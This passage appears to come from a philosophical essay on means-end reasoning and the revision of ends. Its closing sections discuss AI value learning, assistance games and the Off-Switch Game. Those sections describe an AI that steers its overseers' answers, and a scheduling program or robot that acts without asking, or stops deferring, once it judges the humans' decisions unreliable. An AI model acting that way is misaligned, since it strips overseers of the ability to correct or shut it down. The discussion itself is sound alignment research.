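4. On this supposition, nobody can knowingly fail to take the means to her ends, and "take the means to your ends" guides nobody.
5. But people can fail in this way, as Howard does.
6. So having an end must be more than having a desire that moves one to act. It means committing oneself to the end as something there is reason to pursue, including at times when one doesn't feel like pursuing it.
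7. So there can be no requirement to take the means to one's ends unless there are also norms about which ends to adopt. Instrumental reason cannot stand alone.

Under the second step's supposition, Howard's end is to avoid needles, and he is achieving it. He could still go wrong by believing that herbal tea would cure him, but Hume had already attributed that kind of mistake to the belief.

Korsgaard also rejects the older rationalist view that it is just a fact that people ought to take the means to their ends. Howard could accept this fact, as he accepts that the injections work, and still stay at home. She concludes that the norm must come from the agent's own will. On her view, to will an end is to set oneself to bring it about. If Howard's decision to live past fifty lapsed whenever he felt afraid, he would not have decided anything. *Critical Notice of Christine M. Korsgaard Self-Constitution*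 gives her later formula, that to act is to constitute oneself as the cause of some end.

A Humean can resist the second step. Howard's ends can be his overall pattern of preferences rather than whatever moves him this morning. He gave up smoking, he saves for his retirement, and he will bitterly regret refusing the injections. If his utility function summarises this whole pattern, a single choice can depart from it, and so he can violate the norm. Korsgaard would ask why the pattern should have authority over what Howard wants now. If the Humean answers that Howard really wants a long life, he has singled out some of Howard's desires as the ones to follow, which is already a norm about ends. Korsgaard (2000), in *The Myth of Egoism*, makes a similar point about the popular idea that reason requires people to maximise the satisfaction of their own desires. Someone who always took the means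 to her ends might still not have maximal satisfaction as one of those ends.

The seventh step, in which Korsgaard concludes that there must be *required* ends, is the most ambitious. The commitment described in the sixth is much weaker, requiring only that a person *treat* her end as worth pursuing. A man who devotes his life to a family feud treats revenge as worth pursuing, keeps to it when he is tired or frightened, and can be criticised for botching the means. Korsgaard herself allows for a kind of existentialist hero who takes his own will at one moment to be binding from then on. Up to this point, her argument shows at most that people who reason about means have already taken a position on their ends, not which positions are right.

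### What a person can endorse on reflection

Korsgaard had tried to supply the missing standard in *The Sources of Normativity*, lectures she gave in 1992. She begins with the question "Why should I be moral?", which people ask when morality demands something terrible of them, such as their lives. Korsgaard thinks the question is fair, though some philosophers dismissed it as a confused request for proof that morality is in our interest. She thinks whoever asks it wants an account of rightness they could believe without losing their moral convictions. Bernard Mandeville, an eighteenth-century satirist, claimed that politicians invented virtue to make people manageable. Korsgaard objects that even if he were right about the history, people who believed him would lose their reason to be virtuous.

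This test is an example of reflective endorsement, which means standing back from a desire or end and accepting or rejecting it as a reason to act. Korsgaard thinks human beings can't avoid doing this. A person who notices that she wants something can always ask whether the desire gives her a reason, and once she has asked, the strength of the desire doesn't settle that question.

Korsgaard argues that a person's practical identity, a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living, determines whether a desire gives her a reason to act. A doctor rejects a bribe because taking it would betray what she is. She could give up being a doctor, a mother or a citizen, but she could not give up every identity and still have reasons to act. Korsgaard infers that anyone who acts for reasons must value her own humanity, her nature as a creature that needs reasons, which underlies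 all these roles. She then argues that reasons, like the meanings of words, are public. Someone who hears a stranger say "Stop, you're hurting me" hears words rather than noise, and in understanding them she has already begun to treat the stranger's pain as a reason. Korsgaard concludes that she must therefore value the humanity of others too.

If this argument worked, it would give reflection a standard that applies to every end, including Juliette's. But the philosopher G. A. Cohen, replying to the lectures, gave the example of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. The Mafioso can stand back from a wish to spare someone, ask whether it fits with who he is, and conclude that he has to kill. Korsgaard accepts that the Mafioso has a kind of obligation, but says he also has a deeper one to give up his role, which he would discover if he reflected for long enough. She bases this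 on the argument about humanity, the last part of which is weak because Juliette understands her victims' pleas perfectly well and they add to her enjoyment.

Korsgaard's own requirement that people must be able to violate a norm also causes trouble for her moral theory. If nobody can act without following the moral law, it is hard to see how anyone can act badly. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, answers by distinguishing rules that regulate a practice from rules that constitute it. An agent can break the moral law as a rule that regulates her conduct, but she can't call it into question as a rule that constitutes morality. This explains how wrongdoing is possible, but it also makes the moral law more like the law of a practice, and Juliette will say that she doesn't take part in that practice.

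### Whether coherence is enough

Many philosophers think that Howard's mistake can be described without any claim about the worth of his end. John Broome, among others, treats the instrumental norm as a requirement that a person's attitudes fit together, and gives it wide scope, so that it governs a combination of attitudes:

Rationality requires that (if you intend E and believe that you must intend M to achieve E, then you intend M).

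Because of the brackets, the requirement prohibits only the combination of intending to live past fifty, believing that this depends on intending to have the injections, and not intending to have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* explains that Howard could comply by intending to have the injections, dropping the end, or abandoning the belief. Critics object that the formula treats these as equally good, although talking himself out of the belief would be a strange way for Howard to become rational.

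This view meets Korsgaard's demand that people be able to violate the norm, because an intention is a settled plan that can outlast the desire behind it. The norm also doesn't imply that merely adopting an end gives people reasons, which would let anyone create a reason to do something pointless by deciding to do it. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) objects that being necessary for a worthless end does not count in an action's favour. The nuclear madman would be incoherent if he held back, but that gives him no reason to press the button. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall had similarly held that failing to take the means to one's ends can be irrational without being a failure to respond to one's reasons.

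A person can even plan well for an end that he condemns. In *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, Wallace (2001) agrees with Korsgaard that people have a capacity for choice that goes beyond having beliefs and desires, but questions her view that choosing an end means endorsing it. He points to what he calls cleverness, as when a man might think his plan for revenge contemptible and still carry it out with great skill. Korsgaard could say that the man must see some value in revenge, but then "treating an end as worth pursuing" means little more than pursuing it on purpose. The coherence view handles this case better than hers does.

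It is less clear why anyone should care about coherence. Niko Kolodny, in *Why Be Rational?* (2005), doubted that people have any reason to be coherent as such. He suggested that the demand seems to have force because of what people believe about their reasons. Howard believes that he has excellent reason to stay alive, so refusing the injections looks to him like a mistake. If Kolodny is right, Korsgaard has described the ordinary case correctly, since people feel the norm's force mostly when they think their ends are worth pursuing. But that doesn't show that any end is required.

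### Humean defences

Instrumentalists can also accept the norm of taking the means to one's ends as basic. James Dreier argued in *Humean Doubts about Categorical Imperatives* (2001) that this norm has a special status because no desire could supply it. Suppose Howard fails to take the means to his ends, and somebody gives him a new desire to be rational. The desire won't help, because to act on it he would have to take the means to it. Everyone who acts on reasons must therefore already accept the norm. Dreier sees no similar argument for moral norms, so a Humean can treat the instrumental norm as the only one that every reasoner must follow.

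In *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (2001), Donald Hubin defends the Humean position in a related way. He accepts that nothing deeper supports instrumental norms but denies that this is a defect. Justification has to end somewhere, including for a Kantian who ends it at the value of humanity. Even some admirers of Kant deny that instrumental norms depend on anything further. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, for example, does so while defending Kant's theory of these norms.

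Stephen Finlay thinks that Humeans should not make even this concession. In *Against All Reason?*, he argues that once philosophers admit one norm of reason that doesn't depend on desire, they have no principled ground for refusing others. He also argues that any version of the instrumental norm must pass two tests. It must be reasonable to expect people to comply with the norm, and they must be able to violate it. Some versions pass one test and some pass the other, but none, including Korsgaard's, passes both. Finlay concludes that there is no such norm. On his view, each desire creates its own requirements, so Howard ought to have the injections relative to his desire to live, and ought to avoid them relative to his fear.

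This is consistent, and it avoids Korsgaard's argument because Finlay gives up the fifth step. The drawback is that people who plead with Howard to see the doctor think he is making a mistake, whereas on Finlay's account they can only draw his attention to one desire while his fear draws it to another.

### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard looks for norms that people accept just by being agents. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, asks why anyone should care about being an agent. He imagines a "shmagent", which is very much like an agent but lacks whatever aim Korsgaard thinks agents must have. If she tells the shmagent that it isn't really acting, it can agree and carry on as before.

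*New Shmagency Worries* explains the point with chess. A chess player has to follow the rules, and if she moves her rook diagonally she has stopped playing chess. But the rules don't give her a reason to play chess instead of "shmess", a game that is almost the same. In *Shmagency Revisited*, Enoch adds that the norms built into agency may be just as arbitrary as the desires people happen to have. Those norms would matter if people had an independent reason to be agents, but then they would matter because of that reason and not because they are built into agency.

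Korsgaard's defenders reply that people can't opt out of agency, because anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already looking for reasons, which is what agents do. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues instead that the nature of agency could give agents real reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. Both replies have some force, but they work best for a thin notion of agency, such as asking for reasons and acting on the answers. Korsgaard needs a much richer notion to show that agents must value everyone's humanity, and people can opt out of that one. Cohen's Mafioso, for example, asks for reasons all the time without valuing everyone's humanity.

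### The parity of belief and action

The demand for a proof that would convince an outsider may be unfair, because the norms of belief couldn't meet it either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. If she sees the conflict, shrugs, and asks why her beliefs should be consistent, nobody can convince her by argument, because an argument works only if she accepts what follows from its premises, and she sees no need to do that.

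Lewis Carroll wrote a story about this in 1895. A tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion, so Achilles adds a premise stating that the conclusion follows. The tortoise accepts that too but still won't draw the conclusion, so Achilles has to add another. Dreier modelled his argument about means on this story. Most people think that a reasoner has to draw conclusions at some point, and that someone who never did so would not be reasoning. They don't infer from the story that logic is optional. In a 2024 paper on Kant's foundation for the moral law, Korsgaard asks to whom anyone is supposed to prove that practical reason exists.

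Some philosophers have tried to show that the instrumental norm is a special case of the norm of consistent belief. Wallace argued that a person who intends to do something must believe that she can do it. If she also knows that she can't do it without intending the means, and that she doesn't intend the means, her beliefs conflict. Brunero (2005), in *Two Approaches to Instrumental Rationality and Belief Consistency*, objects to this reduction and finds more promise in Broome's view that the two norms merely have a similar structure.

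The instrumentalists' reply about collapsing bridges doesn't remove the parity, because a collapse is a failure only for people who wanted the bridge to stand and accept that they should choose means that work. Anyone who defends consistency or evidence by their results therefore relies on a practical norm, and can't dismiss practical norms as worthless just because nobody has proved them.

The parity argument is a good answer to the complaint that Korsgaard can't persuade a shmagent. Enoch could also ask why one should be a believer rather than something very similar that ignores consistency, and few people would lose confidence in logic as a result. But the comparison mostly supports norms of form, such as consistency. The cook can't learn from consistency alone whether the eggs are overcooked, so she tastes them. People who agree that ends should be coherent still disagree about what,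 if anything, tests ends the way tasting tests the eggs.

### Systems that only behave as if they followed the norm

The hospital's scheduling program always selects the act with the highest expected utility, so it takes the means to its end more reliably than any manager. But Korsgaard's argument gives no reason to think that the program must regard U₁ as worth pursuing, because the argument applies only to beings that use the norm to guide themselves and can see that they have fallen short of it. If a fault made the program choose an act with a lower score, the engineers would be applying their own standard when they said it had gone wrong, because the program has no view of what it ought to have done.

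Korsgaard could reply that such a program doesn't reason or act, and is only an elaborate tool with which the managers reason. That may well be right, but it also describes Enoch's shmagent. His objection can seem idle when applied to people, since nobody can choose to stop being an agent and go on deliberating. But engineers can choose to build a machine that isn't an agent, and the reply that agency is inescapable doesn't protect anyone from such a machine.

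The program could do almost as much even if it didn't count as a reasoner. Frankfurt's rational wanton deliberates well, and no step in the expected utility formula requires endorsement. A glaucoma patient who loses her appointment because of U₁ is in the same danger whether or not the program reasoned.

Commitment does give people one practical ability, to keep to a plan while their desires change. Howard needs it because his fear comes and goes. A program with a constant utility function is steady without committing itself to anything. A program whose drives fluctuated would need something else to keep it to a plan, but engineers could write a rule that stops it from abandoning one before a set date. The rule would work whether or not the program thought the plan was good.

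The program could also help the managers reflect without reflecting itself. Given enough data, it might predict which targets they would endorse after a month of careful thought, and explain why. But it would use those predictions, like the managers' arguments, only to pursue U₁. Finding an end indefensible would not lead it to stop pursuing that end.

If a machine did treat its end as something it had reason to pursue, an objection to the end would be an objection to something the machine accepted. The managers could ask for its reasons, and the machine might find those reasons bad by its own standards. It might also find them good, as Cohen's Mafioso does, and pursue the end with more conviction.

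## Revising ends through deliberation and experience

People often begin to pursue an end before they know exactly what it is. A woman who wants a useful career finds out what she means by "useful" while choosing between jobs, and she may change her mind after a year in one of them. Several philosophers have built a theory of practical reason on cases like hers. They think people judge ends while pursuing them, by how well the ends fit together and how they turn out in practice, without needing a highest end to measure the rest against.

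### Aristotle on means and ends

Aristotle seems to rule out revising ends through deliberation. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he writes that "we deliberate not about ends but about means". A doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, or an orator about whether to persuade. They assume the end and consider how to reach it.

In his 1962 paper *Deliberation Is of Ends*, the philosopher Aurel Kolnai disputed Aristotle's claim that we deliberate only about means. Choosing a means is purely technical only when the options differ just in how well they work. Usually each option also affects something else the person cares about. If one treatment would cure a musician quickly but damage her hearing, and another would cure her slowly without damaging it, she has to decide how much her hearing matters, which is a question about ends.

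David Wiggins thought that translators had made Aristotle look cruder than he was. In *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975–76), he pointed out that the Greek phrase translated as "means", *ta pros to telos*, is broader than the English word and covers whatever contributes to an end, including the things that make up the end. Someone who wants an interesting holiday may know all about trains and hotels but not yet know what would count as an interesting holiday for him. He deliberates by looking for a description that he can both accept and carry out.

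Scholars still disagree about whether Aristotle meant this. *Nature of deliberation in Aristotle*, an Edinburgh thesis, defends the narrower reading, on which people deliberate only about means. Majithia (2006) also defends it in *Function, Intuition and Ends in Aristotle's Ethics*, arguing that people grasp ends by wishing, a form of rational intuition that is more like seeing than arguing. But even the narrower reading gives instrumentalists little support. Aristotle also says that prudent people have a true conception of the end, so he must think that a person can be wrong about it.

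### Specification

The American philosopher Henry Richardson developed Wiggins's suggestion into a theory in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). He had already argued in his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), that people can rationally establish, specify and reconcile their ends, including those they value solely for their own sake.

Specification means making a vague end more definite in the course of deciding what to do. Richardson gave an exact definition in a 1990 article about moral norms, and it carries over to ends roughly as follows. A new end specifies an old one if:

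1. anything that would achieve the new end would also achieve the old one;
2. the new end adds something about what, when, where, how, why, by whom or for whom;
3. the addition is relevant to the old end.

Suppose a woman wants to make music. Playing quartets with friends specifies that end. Buying a violin is only a means to it, because she could buy one and never play it. Making music on days when the bus is late fails the third condition.

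In his review of Richardson's book, the philosopher Eugene Garver describes the obstacles that Richardson wanted to remove. Many people assume that because we deliberate from ends, we can't deliberate about them. Garver answers with the example of someone who sets out to become a doctor but finds law school more appealing as she learns more about medicine. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick worried that nobody can choose rationally between two ends without measuring both on one scale. Richardson replies that Sidgwick confused generality with authority. Sidgwick expected the judgements that override all others to be a few very general axioms, but some of people's firmest convictions are about particular cases.

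### Looking after a father

A man wants to look after his father, who is 84, lives alone and has fallen twice on the stairs. This end has always seemed to require both keeping his father safe and letting him run his own life, and until now the two never conflicted. His sister has found a place in a good care home, but their father refuses to go.

The son already knows how to satisfy either demand. What he doesn't know is what looking after his father consists in. Two more definite ends would each settle the matter:

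- E₁: to keep his father alive and uninjured for as long as possible.
- E₂: to help his father live as he chooses, and to protect him only from dangers he doesn't understand.

Under E₁ the father goes to the care home, and under E₂ he stays in his house. Either would end the conflict, so that can't be the reason one of them is the rational choice. Richardson holds that the son should adopt the specification that fits best with all his other ends and convictions.

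He tests E₁ against his conviction that he was right to support his mother three years ago, when she refused a last round of chemotherapy. If caring for a parent means keeping her alive for as long as possible, he was wrong to support her. He could give up that conviction, but he holds it more firmly than anything he believes about care homes, and it fits well with E₂.

E₂ has a problem of its own, however. Last winter the son took away his father's car keys after a near miss outside a school. His father understood the danger and was willing to run it, so by E₂ he should have kept the keys. The son is certain that he shouldn't have, and he changes the end again:

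- E₃: to help his father live as he chooses, so long as he endangers nobody else, and to protect him from dangers he doesn't understand.

E₃ also has to fit the rest of the son's life. If helping meant sleeping at his father's house every night, he would lose his marriage. His father stays at home, and the son decides to help three evenings a week and to go through the risks of the stairs with him once more to make sure his father understands them.

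For Richardson, coherence requires ends to support and explain one another as well as be consistent. The son should be able to say why siding with his mother and taking the car keys belong to the same outlook. This makes the test stricter but also vaguer, because people can disagree about what explains what. *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001) raises the further difficulty that the most coherent set of goals may change radically after a small change in circumstances. If the son reworked his end after every bad night, his father could never rely on him. The test must therefore also require some stability over time.

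Specification can't explain every change of end, since by definition it only narrows an end a person already has. It explains the case of Garver's would-be doctor only if medicine had been her way of specifying something vaguer, such as a useful career. If medicine itself was her final end, she dropped it, and the reason has to be how it fit with her other ends.

### Dewey's ends-in-view

The son might find an end that agrees with all his convictions and discover six months later that he can't bear the results. John Dewey (1859–1952), an American pragmatist, thought that people learn about their ends mainly by acting on them.

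Dewey (1964) distinguishes an end-in-view, which is what a person aims at, from the actual outcome. A man's idea of the house he wants to build, for example, is a means of directing his work, and like any other tool it may turn out to be a poor one.

A judgement that something is worth pursuing is therefore a hypothesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, it predicts that if someone acted in a certain way, certain consequences would follow and she would value them. The entry sums this up as "try it, you'll like it". The prediction fails if the consequences don't follow, a mistake that any instrumentalist recognises. It also fails if they follow as she expected but she finds that she doesn't value them.

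A person can learn a good deal about an end before acting on it. The entry describes a walker on her way to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. She considers jumping, then dragging a log across the narrowest part. But the log is thin at one end, she has poor balance, and there is a hungry-looking bear on the far side. After working out what reaching the lake would involve, she no longer wants to go. Dewey thinks it is irrational to treat an end as fixed before investigating what achieving it would require and what would result.

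Dewey held that means and ends form a continuum, because whatever people achieve has further effects. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he illustrates this with Charles Lamb's comic essay on the discovery of roast pork. A boy burns down his father's house with the pigs inside, tastes the roast pork and likes it. The neighbours start burning down their own houses to get it. In the version told in The Harvard Crimson's *Cooked and Roasted* (1922), they eventually see that this is a costly way to get a few pork chops. Dewey remarks that if ends had value independently of their means, nothing the neighbours did would be absurd, since they wanted roast pork and got it.

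The story is a good argument against considering one end at a time, but a weaker one against instrumentalists, who can reply that the neighbours also wanted their houses. It also fits how many organisations go wrong. Bristol's eye hospital met its waiting-time target by a method that did harm, much as Lamb's villagers got their pork by burning down houses. Dewey thought the maxim "the end justifies the means" got its bad name from people who let a sincerely professed end excuse their methods without looking at what those methods brought about.

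Dewey accepted general ends such as health, but no fixed highest good. McDonald explains in *Dewey's Theory of Values* that Dewey thought people form the general idea of health by induction, from dealing with one illness after another, and then use it to investigate the next case. McDonald also quotes Dewey as measuring how much people value an end by the care they take over the means, rather than by how precious they say it is. By that measure, a health service that lets hospitals choose not to record how long follow-up eye patients wait values those patients' sight less than it claims to.

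### Learning what is worth pursuing

Dewey says little about how liking something can teach a person. Eames, a commentator on Dewey's theory of value, asks what principle connects the immediate experience of valuing with the thinking that follows, and whether Dewey adequately explained the connection. Elijah Millgram's *Practical Induction* (1997) offers an explanation.

Practical induction is reasoning from particular experiences to a general conclusion about what is worth pursuing. *Hard Truths, Soft Lies, Solitary Thoughts* (2011), a review of one of Millgram's later books, describes it as a way for agents to learn from the new and the unfamiliar. The woman who tries law, hates it and becomes a gardener reasons this way. Drafting contracts bored her, and so did a trial she had looked forward to. She infers that legal work isn't worth her time, much as someone who has eaten several sour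 apples from a tree infers that the next will be sour too. On Millgram's view, her boredom and her later pleasure in gardening are both evidence about what is worth doing, and neither has to reflect a desire she already had. She had never wanted to garden, because she had never tried it.

One of Millgram's arguments starts from the fact that people can't decide to want something just because they would profit from wanting it. Suppose the woman's firm offers her £10,000 to want to become a partner. She might take the money and work for the promotion, but knowing that the desire would earn her money won't make her want to be a partner. Millgram explains this by saying that to want something, a person must think it good in some way, so desires respond to reasons. This doesn't quite follow, because people can't give themselves headaches at will either, and headaches don't respond to reasons.

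His argument from novelty is better. Someone whose ends were all set before she had any experience of the world would have nothing to guide her when she met possibilities those ends didn't cover. People constantly meet such possibilities, and most find new things to care about. An instrumentalist can reply that they were always looking for pleasure. But the gardener took her pleasure as a sign that the work was worth doing, and she may keep doing it when it gives her none.

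Like any induction, hers can go wrong. She may have had a bad employer, in which case she should try another firm before deciding against law. It is harder for her to check whether her boredom is evidence of anything except her own temperament. She could use touch to check something she thought she saw, but she can check her boredom only against further reactions, her own and other people's. This hardly matters in choosing a career, where she mostly needs to know what suits her. It matters a great deal for Juliette, who has enjoyed every one of her crimes, because her enjoyment may be evidence only about herself and not about whether the crimes were worth committing.

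### Whether revision only uncovers a deeper end

An instrumentalist will say that nobody in these examples revised a final end. On this view, the son had always cared more about his father's independence than about his safety, and remembering his mother made him realize it. The gardener had always wanted to enjoy her days, and law was a failed means to that end.

This is sometimes true, and people sometimes say it of themselves. As a claim about every case, it has the same defect as Häggström's answer to Lindenfors, because anyone can supply a suitable deeper end after the event, but naming it beforehand is much harder. If the instrumentalist names a definite end, such as avoiding boredom, he will find people who gave it up for a sick parent or a cause. If he names a broad one, such as a good life, the son will have to specify that end too before he can use it to decide whether his father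 should go into care. Garver quotes the philosopher Charles Taylor making a related point about Aristotle, that contemplation helps make a life good rather than getting its value from being part of a good life.

The instrumentalist might instead say that people have many ends with fixed weights and deliberate by adding up the weights. Dewey answers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with the example of a man buying a suit. The man usually cares more about price and durability than about style, but he needs this suit for job interviews and may decide that style should count for more. Dewey concludes that people assign the weights as they choose. The example doesn't prove this, because a fixed utility function scores whole outcomes and can give style a higher score when the suit is for interviews. The man also values style here largely as a means to a job.

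The son's case supports Dewey better. The things he cared about beforehand don't seem to have determined how much independence mattered relative to safety. If such a weight already existed, he and everyone else could have discovered it only by seeing what he decided.

*The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality* describes a simpler view, which uses only principles for deriving means from ends and for keeping ends coherent. On this theory, someone who realises she can't both swim in a race and watch a soccer match gives up one end or the other. The son could learn from it that he can't pursue both E₁ and E₂, but not which to keep. An account of his rationality would leave out his reasons for preferring E₂.

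Dewey concedes that deliberation always takes some likings for granted, and at some point meets "the brute act of holding something dear". But he adds that a person can appraise the same liking later, perhaps because of what happened when she acted on it. The regress of standards then stops at different places on different occasions, and no end is permanently exempt from assessment. Richardson similarly holds that it is "the sovereign deliberator who declares closure" in an argument about ends, not an ultimate principle.

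Frankfurt's account of decisive commitment was open to the complaint that fanatics can also commit themselves and declare closure. Richardson's deliberator, unlike the fanatic, may have to reopen the question when her other ends or her experience count against her answer. Garver points out that not everyone will welcome this. Some people may prefer to hold their ends without reasons, because further reasoning could later undermine an end that they had defended by reasoning.

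### Coherent and terrible ends

Marcuse reviewed Dewey's *Theory of Valuation* while fascist governments were in power, and asked whether Dewey's method could condemn them. Dewey counts a desire as reasonable if the person formed it after considering the conditions that would decide the outcome. Marcuse replied that the desires behind fascism could pass this test, because they had not arisen casually and they took full account of obstacles and resources. He called them "frightfully reasonable". By the same standard, the people who went on resisting were unreasonable, because everything known about the likely consequences counted against resisting and they could have verified their values only by winning.

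Dewey had considered the case of successful oppression, and proposed that people compare their present values with the history behind them. They would then see that some of these values began with a small group protecting its privileges, which Dewey thought would surely lead them to reconsider. Marcuse thought this hope was unfounded. Fascism satisfied desires common far outside the ruling class, including the desire for strong protection, the lust for cruelty and the wish to be relieved of deciding for oneself. He concluded that Dewey must have preferred freedom to its opposite before testing anything.

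Marcuse seems right about this, although the history would still matter to supporters whom the privileged group had deceived. Dewey's treatment of malice depends on a similar starting point. He condemns pleasure in others' suffering mainly because it leads to cruelty, and he identifies the good with what people of foresight and wide sympathies desire. Someone without sympathy could apply the experimental method very carefully and learn only which cruel acts she most enjoyed.

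Coherence has the same limit, and specification can even make matters worse. A Mafioso who believes in loyalty and in protecting the weak has ends that conflict with his work. He can remove the conflict by specifying loyalty as loyalty to his family and "the weak" as those under its protection. His code of honour explains why outsiders don't count, so the exception isn't arbitrary and his ends support one another, as Richardson's test requires.

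The coherence test is still useful to people whose convictions are mostly decent. A slaveholder who loves his own children and hates to see a family separated has convictions that count against selling someone else's child. People's ends usually conflict in this way, so a critic can often use some of a person's ends to challenge others. But the test can't rule out a terrible set of ends that fit together, and a person whose convictions were mostly cruel could become more coherent by dropping the kind ones.

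### What this kind of revision requires

To revise its ends as the son does, an agent needs several ends, so that one can count against another. At least some must be vague enough to leave a question open. The agent also needs responses to experience, such as boredom, pleasure or distress, that its present end doesn't fix in advance and that can change what it pursues.

The hospital's free appointment shows how a utility maximiser differs. Suppose the managers agree that a patient's loss of sight is much worse than a late appointment, but have never settled how much worse. Let w be the number of late appointments that would be as bad as one patient losing her sight. A utility function can then award one point if the new patient is on time and subtract w if the glaucoma patient loses her sight. With the same illustrative probabilities as before, giving the appointment to the new patient (act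 A) or to the glaucoma patient (act B) scores:

EU(A) = 1 − 0.10w

EU(B) = −0.02w

Act A is better if w is below 12.5, and act B is better if w is above 12.5. If the managers would accept any w from 5 to 100 as a fair reading of "much worse", their end doesn't determine who gets the appointment.

They can settle the question as the son did, by looking for a conviction they hold more firmly. Suppose the hospital keeps an eye surgeon on call at night, which causes about 60 late appointments for every patient whose sight it saves, and the managers are certain this is right. Then w must be at least 60, and the glaucoma patient gets the appointment.

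This question doesn't arise for a program running on U₂. The program has more than one end in one sense, since U₂ includes both punctuality and sight. But its designers fixed w at 100 before it made any decision, which settles every possible trade-off and leaves no vagueness to resolve. A program running on U₁ has no vagueness to resolve either, because w is 0 and it has a single end.

Evidence changes these programs' probabilities but not w. But a manager who meets a patient who has gone blind may be shaken and begin to doubt a figure she had thought reasonable. Her distress is fallible evidence, but it can count against her end.

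These limits apply to an agent with one fixed utility function, and a machine of another design might not share them. Some algorithms infer an objective from evidence, so their current estimate of it can be wrong. But they treat w as a number that already has a correct value, and there may have been no such value before the managers thought about the surgeon on call.

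## Machines that learn what they are meant to pursue

Engineers can leave w unspecified instead of fixing it at 100. The scheduling program then starts with many possible utility functions, assigns each a probability, and updates the probabilities based on what the managers do. If they keep an eye surgeon on call at night, for example, the program calculates that their w is probably at least 60.

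### From a fixed objective to an uncertain one

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), the AI researcher Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that learns what it is meant to pursue. He argued that agents built to maximise a reward signal would have a goal that doesn't match human goals. According to the forum post *Value learners & wireheading*, his agent chooses by considering each future it could bring about, working out how probable each utility function would be given everything it would have observed by then, and scoring that future by those functions, weighted by their probabilities.

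Such an agent partly controls what it will observe, so it may be able to steer what it learns. A program that already favoured short queues might word its questions so that the managers' answers favoured them too. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) works out when this problem arises for some types of agents and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

Later researchers added the person to the model as a second player. In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and share one reward function, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state of the environment, aᴴ and aᴿ are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ represents what the person wants. Only the person knows θ at the start, so the machine has to learn what she wants while helping her. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to papers from 2014 and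 2016 that used other names for it.

To learn what a person wants by watching her behaviour, the machine also needs a model of how she would behave if she wanted something else. For example, if the law requires a Saturday clinic, a manager who opens one reveals little about her priorities. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that what the machine concludes depends on the person's whole way of choosing as well as on the act it sees.

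Stuart Russell popularised the approach in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He proposed that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. Such a machine learns what people prefer, but its designers decide that it should serve those preferences.

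### When it pays to ask

Suppose the scheduling program is considering turning a follow-up clinic into a clinic for new patients. The change is worth +10 if the managers want it and −20 if they don't. Leaving the clinic alone is worth 0, and asking first costs 1, because it delays the rota. Let p be the probability that the managers want the change:

EU(act) = 10p − 20(1 − p)

EU(ask) = 10p − 1

The second formula has no −20 in it because the program leaves the clinic alone if the managers say no.

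| Probability that they want it | Act at once | Ask first | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 9.4 | 8.8 | 0 |

The program asks the managers when p, its estimate of the probability that they would approve of a change, is 0.6, and goes ahead without asking when p is 0.98. Asking avoids an expected loss of 20(1 − p), which is smaller than the penalty for asking once p is above 0.95. If the 0.98 estimate is accurate, the managers will object to about one such change in fifty and hear of it only afterwards, which they may find acceptable. But a program that had learned from a few untypical weeks could also arrive at 0.98, and under the formula it would still go ahead without asking.

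Uncertainty alone doesn't make the program ask. If it could learn nothing more about the managers' wishes, a program with p at 0.6 would behave exactly like one with a fixed utility of −2 for the change. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, start from this observation. In their game a robot can act at once without human oversight, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. Waiting costs nothing. If the human always chooses what is better for her, the robot never does worse by waiting. It does strictly better as long as it thinks the plan might be good for her and might be bad. Its incentive to wait is

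Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0)}

where U is what the plan is worth to the human. The first term is what the robot gains by waiting instead of switching itself off, and the second is what it gains by waiting instead of acting at once. With the hospital's figures, Δ is the smaller of 6 and 8 when p is 0.6, and the smaller of 9.8 and 0.4 when p is 0.98. An incentive of 0.4 disappears as soon as asking costs 1.

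This robot treats a human reaching for its off switch as someone who may know that its plan is bad, whereas a paperclip maximiser treats her as an obstacle to making paperclips.

The robot's deference also depends on how good it thinks the human's decisions are. Suppose asking has no drawback except that the managers sometimes misunderstand the question and give the wrong answer. At p = 0.98, the program does better without them once they are wrong more than about 4% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off. A machine that underestimated adults' decisions would ignore them for the same reason. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it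 is uncertain about what she wants.

### A larger assistance game

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in settings with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues created one in an environment based on Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A player builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Placing or removing a block correctly scores +1, and doing so incorrectly scores −1. A standard learning algorithm ended up building almost nothing, because its early guesses were mostly wrong and lost points.

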